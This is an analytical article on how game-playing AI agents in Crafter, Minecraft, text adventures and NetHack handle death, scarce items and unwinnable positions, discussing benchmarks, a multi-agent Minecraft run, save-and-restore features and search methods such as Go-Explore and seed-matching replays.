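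Every method completed fewer than 30% of the achievements on average, or fewer than seven of the 22. The experts in Hafner's recordings averaged about 14, though with a limit of 10,000 steps. The language-model figures come from a small model because the researchers couldn't afford to test the most capable ones. They also allowed the model only 100 requests per run, which probably favoured players whose programs could perform many actions per request.

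The researchers also varied how dangerous the world was by removing the zombies, keeping the normal number, or doubling it, and trained players separately in each setting. Written advice helped when there were few zombies but not when there were many. Only the researchers' own method, in which a coding agent searched the records of past runs and rewrote the programs, beat the player without lessons in all three settings.

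As the number of zombies rose, more of this player's programs dealt with creatures or combat. The player was adapting to greater danger, as a prudent player should. But the count included any program that mentioned creatures or combat, so it can't show whether the player became quicker to retreat or better at killing zombies.

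## Minecraft: deaths that cost belongings but not the run

Crafter ends the run when the character dies, but under Minecraft's ordinary rules an agent can die hundreds of times and still win. An agent that takes this into account should often put protecting its belongings ahead of staying alive.

### The ordinary rule and the Hardcore rule

Under the ordinary rule, a player that dies returns to its bed or, if it has no bed, to the area where it first appeared. The items it drops last five minutes at most, and lava, fire or an explosion can destroy them sooner. Anything the player built or stored in a chest usually remains, so a player can limit its losses by leaving valuables in a chest and putting a bed close to where it works.

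Few of the losses from dying in Minecraft are lasting. *Odyssey* (2024), a system for language-model players, gives the size of a Minecraft world as 30 million by 30 million blocks. A player can find more of almost anything in a world that large, so a player who loses a diamond pickaxe loses only the time it takes to make another.

In Hardcore mode, players can't respawn at their bed after dying. The mode also fixes the difficulty at Hard, where monsters do more damage and hunger can kill. Digital Trends' *Streamer's five-year hardcore Minecraft run is ended by a baby zombie* describes how the streamer Philza lost the longest Hardcore run on record. Philza killed a couple of zombies from a spot they couldn't reach, then jumped down into the cavern, where the baby zombie attacked. The run had lasted five years, which requires a very low average risk of death, but one jump was enough to end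 it.

Some people impose a similar rule on themselves. PC Gamer's *The Minecraft Experiment, day 10* is a diary entry by a player who deleted the whole world after each death. After losing a favourite world, the player dismissed the next one as "just a bunch of blocks", took too many risks with a skeleton and died again. In the break-even formula, the new life had a low continuation value, so the player had less reason to protect it. One diary entry can't establish the cause, but it does show that a player under a one-life rule can value some lives less than others.

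### How researchers change the rules

Researchers often soften the game's dangers to test other abilities. *MCU* (2023), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, stays close to Minecraft's ordinary rule for death. The agent keeps its memory after dying, so it can adjust its behaviour within the same run.

*JARVIS-1* (2023) tested an agent with a memory of past experience on more than 200 tasks, under settings that made death much less serious. The researchers set the difficulty to Peaceful, which removes hostile monsters, kept the world in permanent daylight and let the agent keep its items when it died. Lava and falls could still kill it, but it lost little more than time. A high success rate under these rules shows that an agent can find and make things, but is almost no evidence of how cautious it is.

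In other tests, agents can't benefit later from what they save. *Odyssey* also uses Peaceful difficulty, and before each round it moves the agent to a new place and empties its inventory. *EviCraft* (2026) divides survival play into eleven separate stages, each with its own supplies. The fighting kit includes an iron sword, a shield, a chestplate and 32 pieces of cooked beef. In one stage, where the agent must get blaze powder from a fire-throwing monster, it also receives a bow and 64 arrows, and it has no reason to save any arrows for the next stage.

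Separate stages make it easier to see where agents fail. In *EviCraft*, agents that reached their targets sooner still completed few stages because they had trouble fighting by calling one program at a time. A death in such a fight may be due to clumsy controls rather than recklessness.

A time limit can make an ordinary death almost as damaging as a permanent one. A later version of Hafner's Dreamer agent learned to find diamonds in Minecraft using rewards for intermediate steps. According to Scientific American, the researchers reset the game every 30 minutes, and Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. Expert human players take 20 to 30 minutes. An agent that loses its tools 20 minutes into such a run has little chance of finding a diamond before the reset, even if the rules let it return, though it keeps the rewards it has already earned.

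*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, which learned the diamond task without having to die in the real game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play and practised inside its own simulation of Minecraft, so any deaths it learned from were either recorded or simulated. This is closer than ordinary reinforcement learning to how a person has to learn about a deadly danger without trying it, although the agent still needed records of other players' mistakes or a simulation accurate enough to reproduce them.

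### Twenty-seven hours and 605 deaths

In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a run in which they kept the ordinary death rule and set a much larger goal. Four Gemini 4 Argon agents, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world, had to defeat the Ender Dragon. The difficulty was Easy, at which monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill.

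Each agent controlled one player by writing short JavaScript programs, such as one to walk somewhere and mine all the nearby iron. The programs used Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots, and returned text about the player's health, position and surroundings. The game instructions were a single paragraph with no strategy. The agents also had more general instructions to check the results of their actions and record lessons in a shared memory.

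The agents divided the work and had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, a fiery underworld, within two hours. There they had to collect materials for Eyes of Ender, which point the way to the dragon's portal and then open it. Each eye is made from blaze powder and a pearl from a monster called an Enderman. The team had 15 pearls after five and a half hours, but getting blaze powder home took more than six hours.

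In the eleventh hour, an agent called janesick threw two eyes of ender from different places and calculated where their paths crossed. The estimate was 43 metres from the portal room. The team lit the portal 13 hours and 17 minutes into the run, then spent nearly 14 hours in the End, the dragon's realm. About 21 hours into the run, an agent called auratian worked out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. The agents climbed stacks of dirt beside the pillars and destroyed the crystals. The dragon died 39 minutes after they destroyed the last one, 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program.

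The players died 605 times before the win, or about once every 11 minutes for each player. Monsters caused most deaths, and the dragon alone caused 69. Players also drowned and burned, and some died on purpose, so the total isn't a count of mistakes.

Even so, it is a high number for Easy difficulty, and the way the agents played probably contributed. NetHack pauses until the player presses a key, but the Minecraft world kept moving while the agents read results and wrote code. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. For much of the rest, the character stood wherever its last program had left it, unless a background program was controlling it. The agents wrote a few background programs, including one that kept a character afloat in water.

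A program could also keep running after conditions had changed. Half the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds, a long time in a fight, and 22% ended in an error. The agents had to foresee danger and write the retreat into the program before running it, whereas a person at a keyboard can back away as soon as a monster appears.

Mineflayer gave the agents exact information about nearby creatures and blocks, including blocks hidden behind solid rock, which was a large advantage over a human player. Limited visibility is therefore unlikely to explain most of the deaths. But an agent could still write a program that didn't use this information.

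### Spending lives and protecting items

The agents sometimes died deliberately to leave the End, because dying is the only way out until the dragon is killed and the portal home opens. They jumped into the void around the island and respawned at their beds, as human players do. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped within six minutes because the dragon had got stuck. Once they had all left, the game could unload the End and reset the dragon.

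These jumps would be disastrous in a one-life game, but here they were sensible. A player whose bed was in the village had to travel 1.3 kilometres to get back to the portal, which takes about five minutes at normal walking speed. However, items that fall into the void are lost for good, so a careful player puts its valuables in a chest before jumping. Whether a player does this is better evidence of care than whether it jumps.

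The team treated the Eyes of Ender very differently. When auratian drowned on the way to the portal while carrying all twelve, its teammate bulicame was only 8 metres away. Both janesick and auratian told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish. Recovering the eyes took about half of the five minutes available.

A rough calculation shows why the same player should be bold when empty-handed and careful when carrying the eyes. Suppose a dangerous shortcut saves two minutes. If dying costs only a five-minute walk, the shortcut is worth taking at any risk of death up to 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%. Now suppose the player has the eyes, and replacing them would take another two hours. The limit falls to 2 / (2 + 125), or about 1.6%. (The first set took the team more than ten hours, but a second would have been quicker because the agents knew where to find the materials.)

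If a nearby teammate would recover the eyes three times out of four, dying with them loses an average of 35 minutes, and the acceptable risk rises to about 5.4%. Agents that plan for a rescue can therefore reasonably take more risks. The agents acted quickly to limit the damage, but it is unclear from the drowning whether auratian had counted on help when it set out.

A team that wanted to avoid any return trip to the Nether had reason to let one player carry all twelve eyes. If each carrier had a 10% chance of dying on the way, splitting the eyes among four players would raise the chance of losing some of them from 10% to 34%, and any shortage could send the team back. Splitting them does make losing all twelve much less likely, so a risk-averse team might prefer it.

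The agents also reduced some dangers in advance. To collect pearls, three of them built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. An Enderman teleports towards a player who looks at it, but it is almost three blocks tall and can't fit inside, so the agents could provoke Endermen while staying hard to reach. They also put the pearls in a shared chest so that they wouldn't lose the whole supply in a later death. The team built another shelter beside the place where blazes appeared.

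The shelters are good evidence that the agents could plan for a danger before meeting it. They may have learned to build shelters from human players, though, since Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. Storing the pearls in a chest was a simpler precaution, like gathering food early in NetHack.

The team adopted some of its other precautions after mistakes that lost it valuable items. An agent burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, and a fireball from a Ghast, a floating monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix. Between attempts to kill the dragon, the agents also wrote rules never to wait on the arrival platform and to approach the dragon only while it was perched.

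The agents wrote rules partly because their general instructions asked them to record lessons so that they would not meet the same obstacle twice, but they chose the content themselves. They learned some of it by dying repeatedly, which a player with one life couldn't do. The run is much better evidence that the agents could learn from losses than that they could avoid a first loss.

The final fight has the same ambiguity. Bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left when the dragon died. A player who can respawn should usually keep attacking a nearly beaten dragon, but a Hardcore player in the same position might have to retreat and eat, depending on how close the dragon was to dying.

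### Two other wins

Faldor and colleagues also mention two community projects that had recently beaten the dragon. In AI Bengineering's project, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty on September 15, 2026. It chose from 37 high-level Minecraft tools, whereas the Gemini agents wrote all their own programs on top of the standard library. Malde's project paired a planner with a model that selected actions. It won on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for speedruns (attempts to finish a game as fast as possible).

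The paper doesn't give either project's death count, so the three wins can't be ranked by how cautiously the agents played. The Claude agent faced stronger monsters and had no teammates to recover its belongings, so its win is more impressive in those respects. But its tools may have handled details that the Gemini agents had to program themselves. Peaceful difficulty removes most of what killed the Gemini team, and a fixed world lets a developer learn the route and its dangers beforehand.

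Even complete death counts would be hard to interpret. A lone agent on Normal difficulty might die less often because it was more careful, because it had better combat tools, or because there was only one player who could die. Measuring deaths per player-hour would adjust for the number of players, but deliberate deaths would still inflate the rate. A fairer comparison would also record what each player was carrying when it died and how much of it was recovered.

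### Playing with one life

At least one AI player has won in Hardcore, though on a livestream rather than in a controlled test. GameSpot's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* describes an AI character on Twitch that won on its 87th run. Before that, it had developed a habit of digging straight down and had drowned in a lake.

The winning run is weak evidence of caution because people helped to keep the character alive. A human player named Crelly spent most of the late game distracting Neuro-sama from danger. The character also wore a carved pumpkin, which stops Endermen from attacking a player who looks at them but blocks most of the view. The number of attempts further weakens the evidence, because a player with a 1% chance of winning each run would have a 58% chance of at least one win in 87 runs.

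The Gemini agents would also need to play very differently in Hardcore. A player that died once every 11 minutes on average would have about a 0.4% chance of surviving an hour. The agents had little reason to avoid many of those deaths and might have played more carefully under another rule, so this figure isn't a forecast. GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win shows that a language-model player can keep one character alive through a very long game, but it had time to think before every turn in NetHack.

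A test of whether agents respond to the penalty for dying should change only that penalty. Switching from Easy to Hardcore would also strengthen the monsters and make hunger deadly. Researchers could instead give the same agent the same worlds and difficulty twice, once under the ordinary rule and once with the run ending at the first death. The instructions would have to state which rule applied. Pausing the world while the model generates its reply would remove deaths caused by slow replies.

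The fairest comparison of the two rules would cover only the time before each character's first death. After that, players under the ordinary rule have lost their equipment and may take risks to recover it, while the run is over for players with one life. Useful measures include health on entering a fight, food carried into the Nether, and how often a player digs straight down without checking for lava, all of which would reveal much more than a single win under each rule.

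A limited number of lives would allow a finer test. Suppose each new life gives a player a 50% chance of winning, whatever happened before. Losing a life then reduces the overall chance of winning much more when few lives are left than when many are.

| Lives left | Chance of winning | Reduction if the player loses one life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 percentage points |
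| 2 | 75% | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 50% | 50 percentage points |

An agent whose only goal is to win should play more carefully with each life it loses. One that plays the same way with ten lives as with one is either ignoring the difference or unable to act on it. Comparing decisions that require little skill, such as whether to eat before a fight, would help show which is the case.

How an agent treats valuable equipment would be especially informative. Under the ordinary rule, a player exploring a dangerous cave may sensibly leave its diamond armour in a chest, because the armour is harder to replace than a life. With one life and no teammates, the player should wear the armour, because it is useless in a chest once the player is dead. An agent that left its best armour at home under both rules would be protecting its belongings out of habit, even when that put its only life at greater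 risk.

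## Text adventures: spent resources and unwinnable positions

In a text adventure, the player can make the game unwinnable by breaking, dropping or using up something essential, often without noticing, whereas a Minecraft player that burns to death in lava knows at once what it has lost. IFDB's *Forgiveness Ratings*, a guide from a database of text adventures, gives the examples of locking the keys in the car and destroying an object that a much later puzzle requires.

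### A broken egg in *Zork I*

A few moves from the start of *Zork I*, the player can climb a tree and take a jewelled egg, which can't be opened by hand. The player can force it open with a sword from the nearby house, but this badly damages the egg and breaks the clockwork canary inside.

The run continues as before, and the player can still put the broken egg in the trophy case. But winding up an intact canary in the forest attracts a songbird that drops a brass bauble, another treasure, while the broken canary only makes a grinding noise. Without the bauble and the full value of the egg and canary, the player cannot reach 350 points, and the game reveals the way to its ending only at the full score. Victory became impossible around move 20, but a good player might not find that out until after move 300, with well over 300 points and nothing left to collect.

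The intended solution is to let the thief, an enemy who roams the dungeon and robs the player, carry the egg to his hideout and open it there. The player then kills him and takes the egg back. Killing the thief too early also makes the game unwinnable, because nobody else can open the egg without damaging it. That mistake is harder to notice than forcing the egg open, because killing an enemy looks like a success.

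The lamp lasts a few hundred turns, and the game warns the player as it dims. Like hunger in NetHack, this limit penalizes slow play. The dungeon also contains a torch that never burns out, but its flame ignites the gas in a coal mine, so a player who drains the lamp before visiting the mine can't safely reach the treasures there. Wasting food does less harm. The player can feed a lunch to a cyclops who blocks the way, but can also scare him off with a single word, so eating the lunch too soon doesn't ruin the run.

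Even an ordinary death can make the game unwinnable because the revived player loses points, as apparently happened to gpt-5.4-pro. Plotkin (2019) remarks in *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited* that this penalty might be considered worse than dying.

### A scale of cruelty

Andrew Plotkin (1996), who writes text adventures, proposed a scale that grades games by how clearly they warn the player of a fatal mistake. He explained each grade in terms of how a player would need to use saved games.

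| Grade | What can go wrong | Saving the player needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Merciful | The player can't get stuck | None, except to stop for the night |
| Polite | The player can die or get stuck, but it is obvious at once | One saved game is enough |
| Tough | The player can get stuck, but sees beforehand that an act is irrevocable | Save before such an act |
| Nasty | The player sees that an act was irrevocable only after doing it | Save before there is any warning |
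| Cruel | The act doesn't look irrevocable even afterwards | Save often and keep the old files |

IFWiki's *Cruelty scale* illustrates the merciful grade with a player who walks past a key, crosses a bridge and comes to a locked door, but can walk back for the key. The grade changes if the bridge collapses. The game is tough if the bridge sways alarmingly before the player steps onto it, and nasty if it looks sound and then crashes down behind the player. The game is cruel if the bridge falls silently, because the player may spend an hour searching for another key.

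By this standard, forcing the egg open in *Zork I* is close to nasty, because the game reports the damage but not its consequences. Killing the thief too early is cruel. Cruelty is fairly unusual among the games in IFWiki's *Category:Works by cruelty scale*, which lists 128 cruel games and 594 merciful ones. But AI researchers often use the 1980s games of Infocom, which published *Zork I*, and some of those are very cruel.

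Plotkin's 2019 essay describes the text adventure *Enchanter*, in which the player finds a powerful scroll that works only once. It can solve any of several puzzles, all but one of which have another solution. If there were four such puzzles in random order and the player used the scroll on the first, the game would stay winnable only one time in four. A prudent player would keep the scroll and look for other solutions, since each puzzle solved without it leaves fewer that might require it.

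Caution can't prevent every such loss. Plotkin, who has also written games, warned in the notes to one of them that common sense or insight would prevent some fatal mistakes, but that sometimes neither would help. Where the game offers no clue, a careful player without a saved game will fail as often as a reckless one.

Players also differ in which dangers they find obvious. In Plotkin's example, some players would save before entering a black temple full of evil chanting, while others would be shocked to die there. A language model that walks in may have missed the hint, or it may have recognized the danger and gone in anyway.

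### Why unwinnable positions are hard to learn from

A reinforcement learning agent can soon connect dying in lava with losing reward, because the reward stops on the next step. After a mistake that makes a text adventure unwinnable, however, the agent may keep earning points at the usual rate. Discounting also means that a bonus for winning hundreds of moves later counts for very little when the agent makes the mistake.

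The missing points are also hard to detect. Suppose breaking the egg lowers an agent's final score by 10 points on average, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 50. The agent would need about 200 runs with a broken egg and 200 with an intact one before the difference was twice its standard error. It would also have to suspect the egg among hundreds of other differences between the runs.

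A value function could in principle learn that a broken egg is a bad sign, but the current screen of text may not mention the damage. Unless the agent remembers it, the agent will give the same estimate for a winnable position and an unwinnable one.

A weak agent may never learn to avoid breaking the egg. If it always dies or gets lost before it could wind up the canary, a broken egg barely affects its results.

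Game designers can reduce the problem by ending the run as soon as it becomes unwinnable. Plotkin's essay says the guidelines for *Cragne Manor*, a collaborative game, asked authors to do this within eight turns, so that players could still undo the mistake. Eight turns was the undo limit in one program for playing such games, which the organisers mistook for a general rule. A designer training an agent could use the same rule so that the penalty comes much sooner after the mistake.

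TextWorld, a tool that generates small text adventures for training agents, does something similar in its cooking games. The player must gather the ingredients in a recipe, cut and cook each one as instructed, and eat the meal. Frying something that should be roasted, or burning it by cooking it twice, loses the game immediately. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) includes sample turns in which frying a red onion or slicing an apple correctly earns a point immediately. An agent can therefore learn from both its successes and its failures within a move. The games still test one kind of caution, reading the recipe before cooking.

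### Trained agents and the grue

Older research on longer games relied mainly on Jericho, an interface by Hausknecht and colleagues that lets programs play text adventures written for people. According to *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Jericho supports 32 games, and their language is much more varied than TextWorld's.

Jericho can also give agents help that a human player wouldn't have. It can make the game's random events happen the same way each time, supply the vocabulary the game understands, and let an agent save and reload positions. It can also list the commands that would change something in the current position, which it finds by trying candidate commands and restoring the game after each one. This list spares the agent many useless commands, but it doesn't separate reversible changes, such as opening a window, from permanent ones, such as smashing a treasure.

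*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (2020), by Ammanabrolu and colleagues, takes its title from the monster that kills players who wander in the dark in *Zork*. Entering the cellar under the house earns 25 points even without a light, so an agent has a strong incentive to go down before it has learned to light the lamp, and the grue then eats it.

The researchers called such places bottlenecks, positions an agent can't get past because it has seen the right series of actions too rarely to learn it. When their agent stopped making progress, it returned to earlier positions, learned a new policy from there, and chained the policies together. It was the first learning agent to get past the grue.

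This was good evidence that rewinding helps an agent explore, but it was little evidence of caution. The agent got past the danger because it could return to a point before its mistake as often as necessary. A player with one life would have had to light the lamp before going down, and the game gives enough warning to do so.

### TextQuests and its automatic saves

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 Infocom games, including *Enchanter* and all three *Zork* games. Such games can take a person more than 30 hours. Each model had 500 steps per game and kept the full history of its run in its context. The researchers ran each game once with Infocom's official hint booklet and once without. Both times, the model could read the printed material that came in the game's box, since some puzzles depend on it.

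The main measure, game progress, is the share of labelled checkpoints reached on the way to the ending. The table shows some of the 2025 results, which newer models have probably beaten.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 of 25 |
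| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 of 25 |

No model finished any game without hints. The hints mostly explain puzzles, but some also remove the need for foresight. The booklet for *Wishbringer* says the player will need the umbrella for a later wish and suggests keeping it. A model that keeps the umbrella after reading this is following advice, so the runs without hints better test whether it saves things for later.

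TextQuests saves the game after every command, and the model can return to any earlier step by typing "restore" and the step's number. Phan and colleagues included this feature partly to let models escape unwinnable positions without starting again. The feature raised progress by more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 6% for the weaker Grok 3 Mini.

The paper doesn't report how often models restored, or how often they did so because they could no longer win. It shows one model restoring to try different approaches to a puzzle, which can save many steps even when a failed attempt would do no lasting harm. The gain in progress could come mostly from such experiments, or from reversing deaths.

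The test also cannot show whether models save before doing something risky, because saving is automatic. On Plotkin's scale, a tough game requires the player to recognise danger in advance. In this test, the player only has to recognise the damage afterwards and choose the right step to return to, which makes tough and nasty games much easier. In a cruel game, a model must still work out that it is stuck and which of several hundred moves caused it.

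Even a model that works this out may not benefit from going back. Suppose it realises at step 400 that it ruined the run at step 30. Restoring would leave it about 100 steps to replay 370 steps of progress, so it might do better to continue and look for checkpoints it can still reach.

Time wasn't the main obstacle for most of these runs, however. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 play on to 800 steps without hints, its progress rose only from 37.8% to 41.2%, a rate about a seventh of its earlier one. Some runs may have been unwinnable by then, but a hard puzzle or an aimless loop would slow progress in the same way.

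TextQuests also scores harm by tracking in-game actions that are harmful to some degree. GPT-5's harm score rose from 17.2 to 26.2 over the same 300 extra steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 15.9 to 39.8, so a longer run gives a model more chances to do harm. A model can also score low by doing very little. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score without hints, 7.4, and also made the least progress. The score measures ethics, so it isn't a good guide to prudence. Reading *Enchanter*'s scroll at the wrong moment is imprudent but hurts nobody, and a player may have to attack someone to win.

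### Whether models save things for later

The best evidence on how models treat scarce items comes from individual runs. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models play *Zork I* in runs of up to 500 moves. In one run, Claude dropped its lantern to mark a path through a maze and later entered a dark area without it.

The rooms in the maze have identical descriptions, so a record of moves alone doesn't show whether a room is new, and marking rooms with objects is a standard way to map them. Gerrits's argument that dropping items was pointless, because Claude could retrace its steps from that record, therefore seems too harsh. Claude's mistake was dropping the one object it needed for every dark room, when a cautious player would have dropped something it could spare.

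A model can also effectively lose an object that the game hasn't permanently taken away, by forgetting where it is or failing to find the way back to it. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a companion article to the benchmark, reports that models playing *Zork I* misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. Models sometimes believed they were carrying things they had never picked up. In *Wishbringer*, most of them struggled to climb back down a cliff, although they only had to reverse the directions they had followed on the way up.

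James (2026), in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, gives a more encouraging example. Claude Opus 5 escaped from a custom 10-room dungeon in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game. It put down a lantern it needed for a puzzle and almost left without it, but went back for it. Before every action, the harness made the model consider which action would teach it most about its current theories.

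That is a good rule for exploring when the player can reverse its actions. It could be a bad one in *Enchanter*, where reading the scroll would teach the player something but also use up the scroll. Under a better rule, the player would also consider what an experiment might destroy. *Meta-TTL* (2026), a study of agents that learn to improve themselves, includes instructions closer to this, for the agent to keep track of one-way changes, timers, hazards and routes back, and to separate what it has observed from what it suspects.

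Gerrits also let the models answer "I give up" if they believed they were irreversibly stuck. Only Claude ever did, when it seemed to be going in circles. ChatGPT kept repeating commands that achieved nothing. A player going in circles can often still win, so Claude may have given up on games that weren't lost. A researcher would need to check each abandoned position to find out.

In these stories, models both neglect and recover essential items, but nobody has counted how often they do either. Scoring rules can discourage looking around first. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* awards achievements for actions such as answering the phone within a game's first 40 turns, though it acknowledges that even skilled human players often explore instead of making steady progress. A model that examined everything before acting would probably score badly on such a test.

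### What a points score hides

Most published scores in *Zork I* are too low to provide much evidence about unwinnable positions. The best model in Gerrits's study, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 points. In *Agentic AI gets lost*, the best of ten runs by ChatGPT's agent mode scored 40, which a player can get by taking the egg, entering the house and going down to the cellar. Aiken (2026) found in *zork-bench* that most models collected no more than a couple of treasures in 500 turns. In an hour of play, people new to the game got no further than the models, so a low score doesn't imply carelessness. Claude has since finished the game from the command line, using information from its training and a little help from the web.

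Knowledge from training also makes success harder to interpret. A model trained on a walkthrough may give the egg to the thief without inferring that forcing it open is risky. Aiken's harness can change the facts of the game, for example by replacing the egg in the tree with a pot of gold under a mushroom. If a model handled the egg carefully but broke the unfamiliar substitute, its earlier care probably came from memory.

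Among stronger players, a points score can rank runs in the wrong order. A player with 330 points and a broken egg can't win, while one with 100 points and every treasure intact still can. The score rises with each treasure found but doesn't fall when the player ruins its chances of winning. Phan and colleagues' checkpoints measure a player's progress better, but they don't show whether it can go any further.

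Automatic saves would allow a more informative measure, the last step at which each run was still winnable. An unwinnable run stays unwinnable unless the player restores an earlier position, so researchers could find this step by checking the middle of the run and then repeatedly halving the part that contains the mistake. A run of 500 steps would take about nine checks. Judging whether a position is winnable can be difficult, but in a well-documented game like *Zork I*, an expert could often tell by checking which objects are broken, missing or out of reach.

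The researchers could then compare that step with what the model did next. A model that restored the game to just before the mistake would have diagnosed it correctly, while one that restored to a later step would have noticed that something was wrong but misjudged the cause. The researchers could also check whether the model had examined the object or read the relevant instructions before the mistake, which would help to separate a careless loss from one that no player could have foreseen.

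## Saves, rewinds and memory carried from one life to the next

By design, TextQuests lets a model undo a fatal mistake with a restore command. NetHack's rules forbid this, but a program that runs its own copy of the game can save the game's state at any moment and return to it after a death. Even when a hero's death is permanent, the player can carry notes or code from that life into the next.

### Why retries change the odds

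Suppose a step in the game succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise kills the hero. By the break-even formula, a player with one life who expects 10 more points from the rest of the run should refuse the step unless success brings more than 90 extra points. If the player can copy the game just before the step, each failure uses only a little computing time. After 44 independent tries, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%.

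Saving after each success helps even more over a long game. Without saves, a hero who needs ten such steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, gets through all of them about once in 10 billion lives. A program that saves after every success needs about ten tries per step, or 100 altogether.

The tries must be independent, however. Computer games usually generate random events with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so an exact copy of the game will produce the same events. A player that repeats the same moves in the copy will die the same way. To avoid this, it has to change its moves or its place in the sequence of random numbers.

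### One win and many discarded copies

The bot SWAGGINZZZ did this to win NetHack in 2019. Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues (2019), in *SWAGGINZZZ*, describe the method:

1. Start a game on a public server as a tourist, a hero who begins with random amounts of gold, food and other items.
2. Look up those items in a database of about 100 gigabytes to find which of some 4.3 billion seeds the server is using. The team can then run an identical game on its own computers.
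3. Have a person guide the hero to a fountain beside a wall. The fountain can grant wishes, and bumping into the wall uses up a random number without using any game time.
4. Copy the private game and let the bot attempt one phase in the copy, such as getting a wish. If it fails, discard the copy, move one place along the random sequence and try again.
5. When an attempt succeeds, keep its moves and start the next phase from there.
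6. Replay the successful moves on the public server.

The public record shows a hero who won without dying, in 2,087 turns and just over seven minutes, but it leaves out all the failed copies. To get the amulet, for example, the bot made a fixed series of jumps without looking at its surroundings, then checked whether it had the amulet. This took a great many attempts but didn't require the bot to judge danger.

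The winning moves worked only while the private and public games stayed identical. For example, the contents of ant nests depended on when the game started, so a replay that passed through a nest worked only if the public game started on the right second out of every three. When bugs made the two games diverge, the team abandoned the public game and began another under a new name. This happened several times before the public win.

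### Searching for a winning path

The Antithesis system searches much more widely. Ryan and colleagues describe it as a tool for exploring the states a program can reach, where people or AI agents specify part of a task and the search fills in the rest. It runs on software that makes a whole computer's behavior exactly repeatable. In November 2026, it could find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, with a median time of under two minutes when it succeeded.

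This is an impressive feat of search, because the number of possible games is enormous and a winning path is very long. Ryan and colleagues point out that earlier wins by bots and language models depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly heroes. Winning on most seeds is much harder to explain by luck.

The 80% is the share of seeds on which the search found at least one winning series of moves, not a survival rate. If a player won only one life in 10,000, a search that tried 50,000 independent lives on each seed would still find a win more than 99% of the time.

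Search can even favour reckless moves. Suppose a careful route takes 1,000 turns and works 99% of the time, while a shortcut takes 50 turns and works 10% of the time. Finding one success takes an average of about 1,010 simulated turns by the careful route and 500 by the shortcut. A search designed to finish quickly should therefore use the shortcut, even though the hero would die nine times out of ten in ordinary play. For this reason, the Antithesis result doesn't show how carefully the system would play if it had only one life.

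*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research precursor of this approach, a method for Atari games that very rarely reward the player. An ordinary learning agent has to survive the whole route to a distant room before it can explore further, and its own experimental moves may kill it on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point and explores from there, adding any new situations to the archive along with the best moves it has found for reaching them.

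Searching with rewinds produces a list of moves that may fail if the game behaves slightly differently. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues therefore used the best lists as demonstrations to train agents that could play with some randomness added. In the Atari game *Gravitar*, the search reached 13,385 points but the trained agents averaged only 7,588. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the trained agents scored 43,791 points against the search's 24,758, partly because they could learn from ten separate searches. A search score can therefore overstate or understate how well an agent will play without rewinding. The Antithesis paths would need a similar training stage before they could show how a player copes with unexpected danger.

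A program can also search ahead without undoing any moves. The *Slay the Spire* program by 8e9f examines about 262,000 positions per move, but it has no access to the seed or the state of the random numbers. It has to plan for a range of possible outcomes and commit to a move before the real game reveals the actual one. Its 90 wins in 100 games are therefore evidence of how well it plays with a single life.

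### Lessons from earlier lives

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares several ways to carry experience from one run to the next. A harness can give the model its complete earlier games, a set of short lessons, a library of reasoning advice, or an improved prompt with a program that picks out important facts. The harness in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* keeps one set of notes for the current run and another that carries over between runs. Because the two sets are separate, a tester could delete the notes that carry over and measure how much they had helped.

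How useful memory is depends partly on whether the next hero enters a new dungeon. In *PRO-LONG*, a "lifetime" consists of five NetHack runs on the same seed, with a full log kept after each death. Each hero starts where the last one did, so the log may help the player find a staircase or avoid a trap it has already met. The best progression was 25.7% in a single run and 40.8% within a lifetime.

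Some of that difference could come from having more tries. Suppose a player with no memory scores 20% in one run out of five and 5% in the rest. Its average is 8%, but its best score in five runs averages about 15%. A fairer test of memory compares players with and without the log over the same number of runs. In that comparison, the log raised scores by a factor of up to 2.2, so the players probably learned something from their earlier lives.

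*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new NetHack games, so they could not benefit from already knowing the dungeon. Each model played ten games, then revised its notes, skills and programs. It began the next ten new games with these files but no memory of the earlier conversations, and repeated the cycle 40 times. The table gives approximate average scores at the start and end.

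| Model | First three batches | Last five batches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
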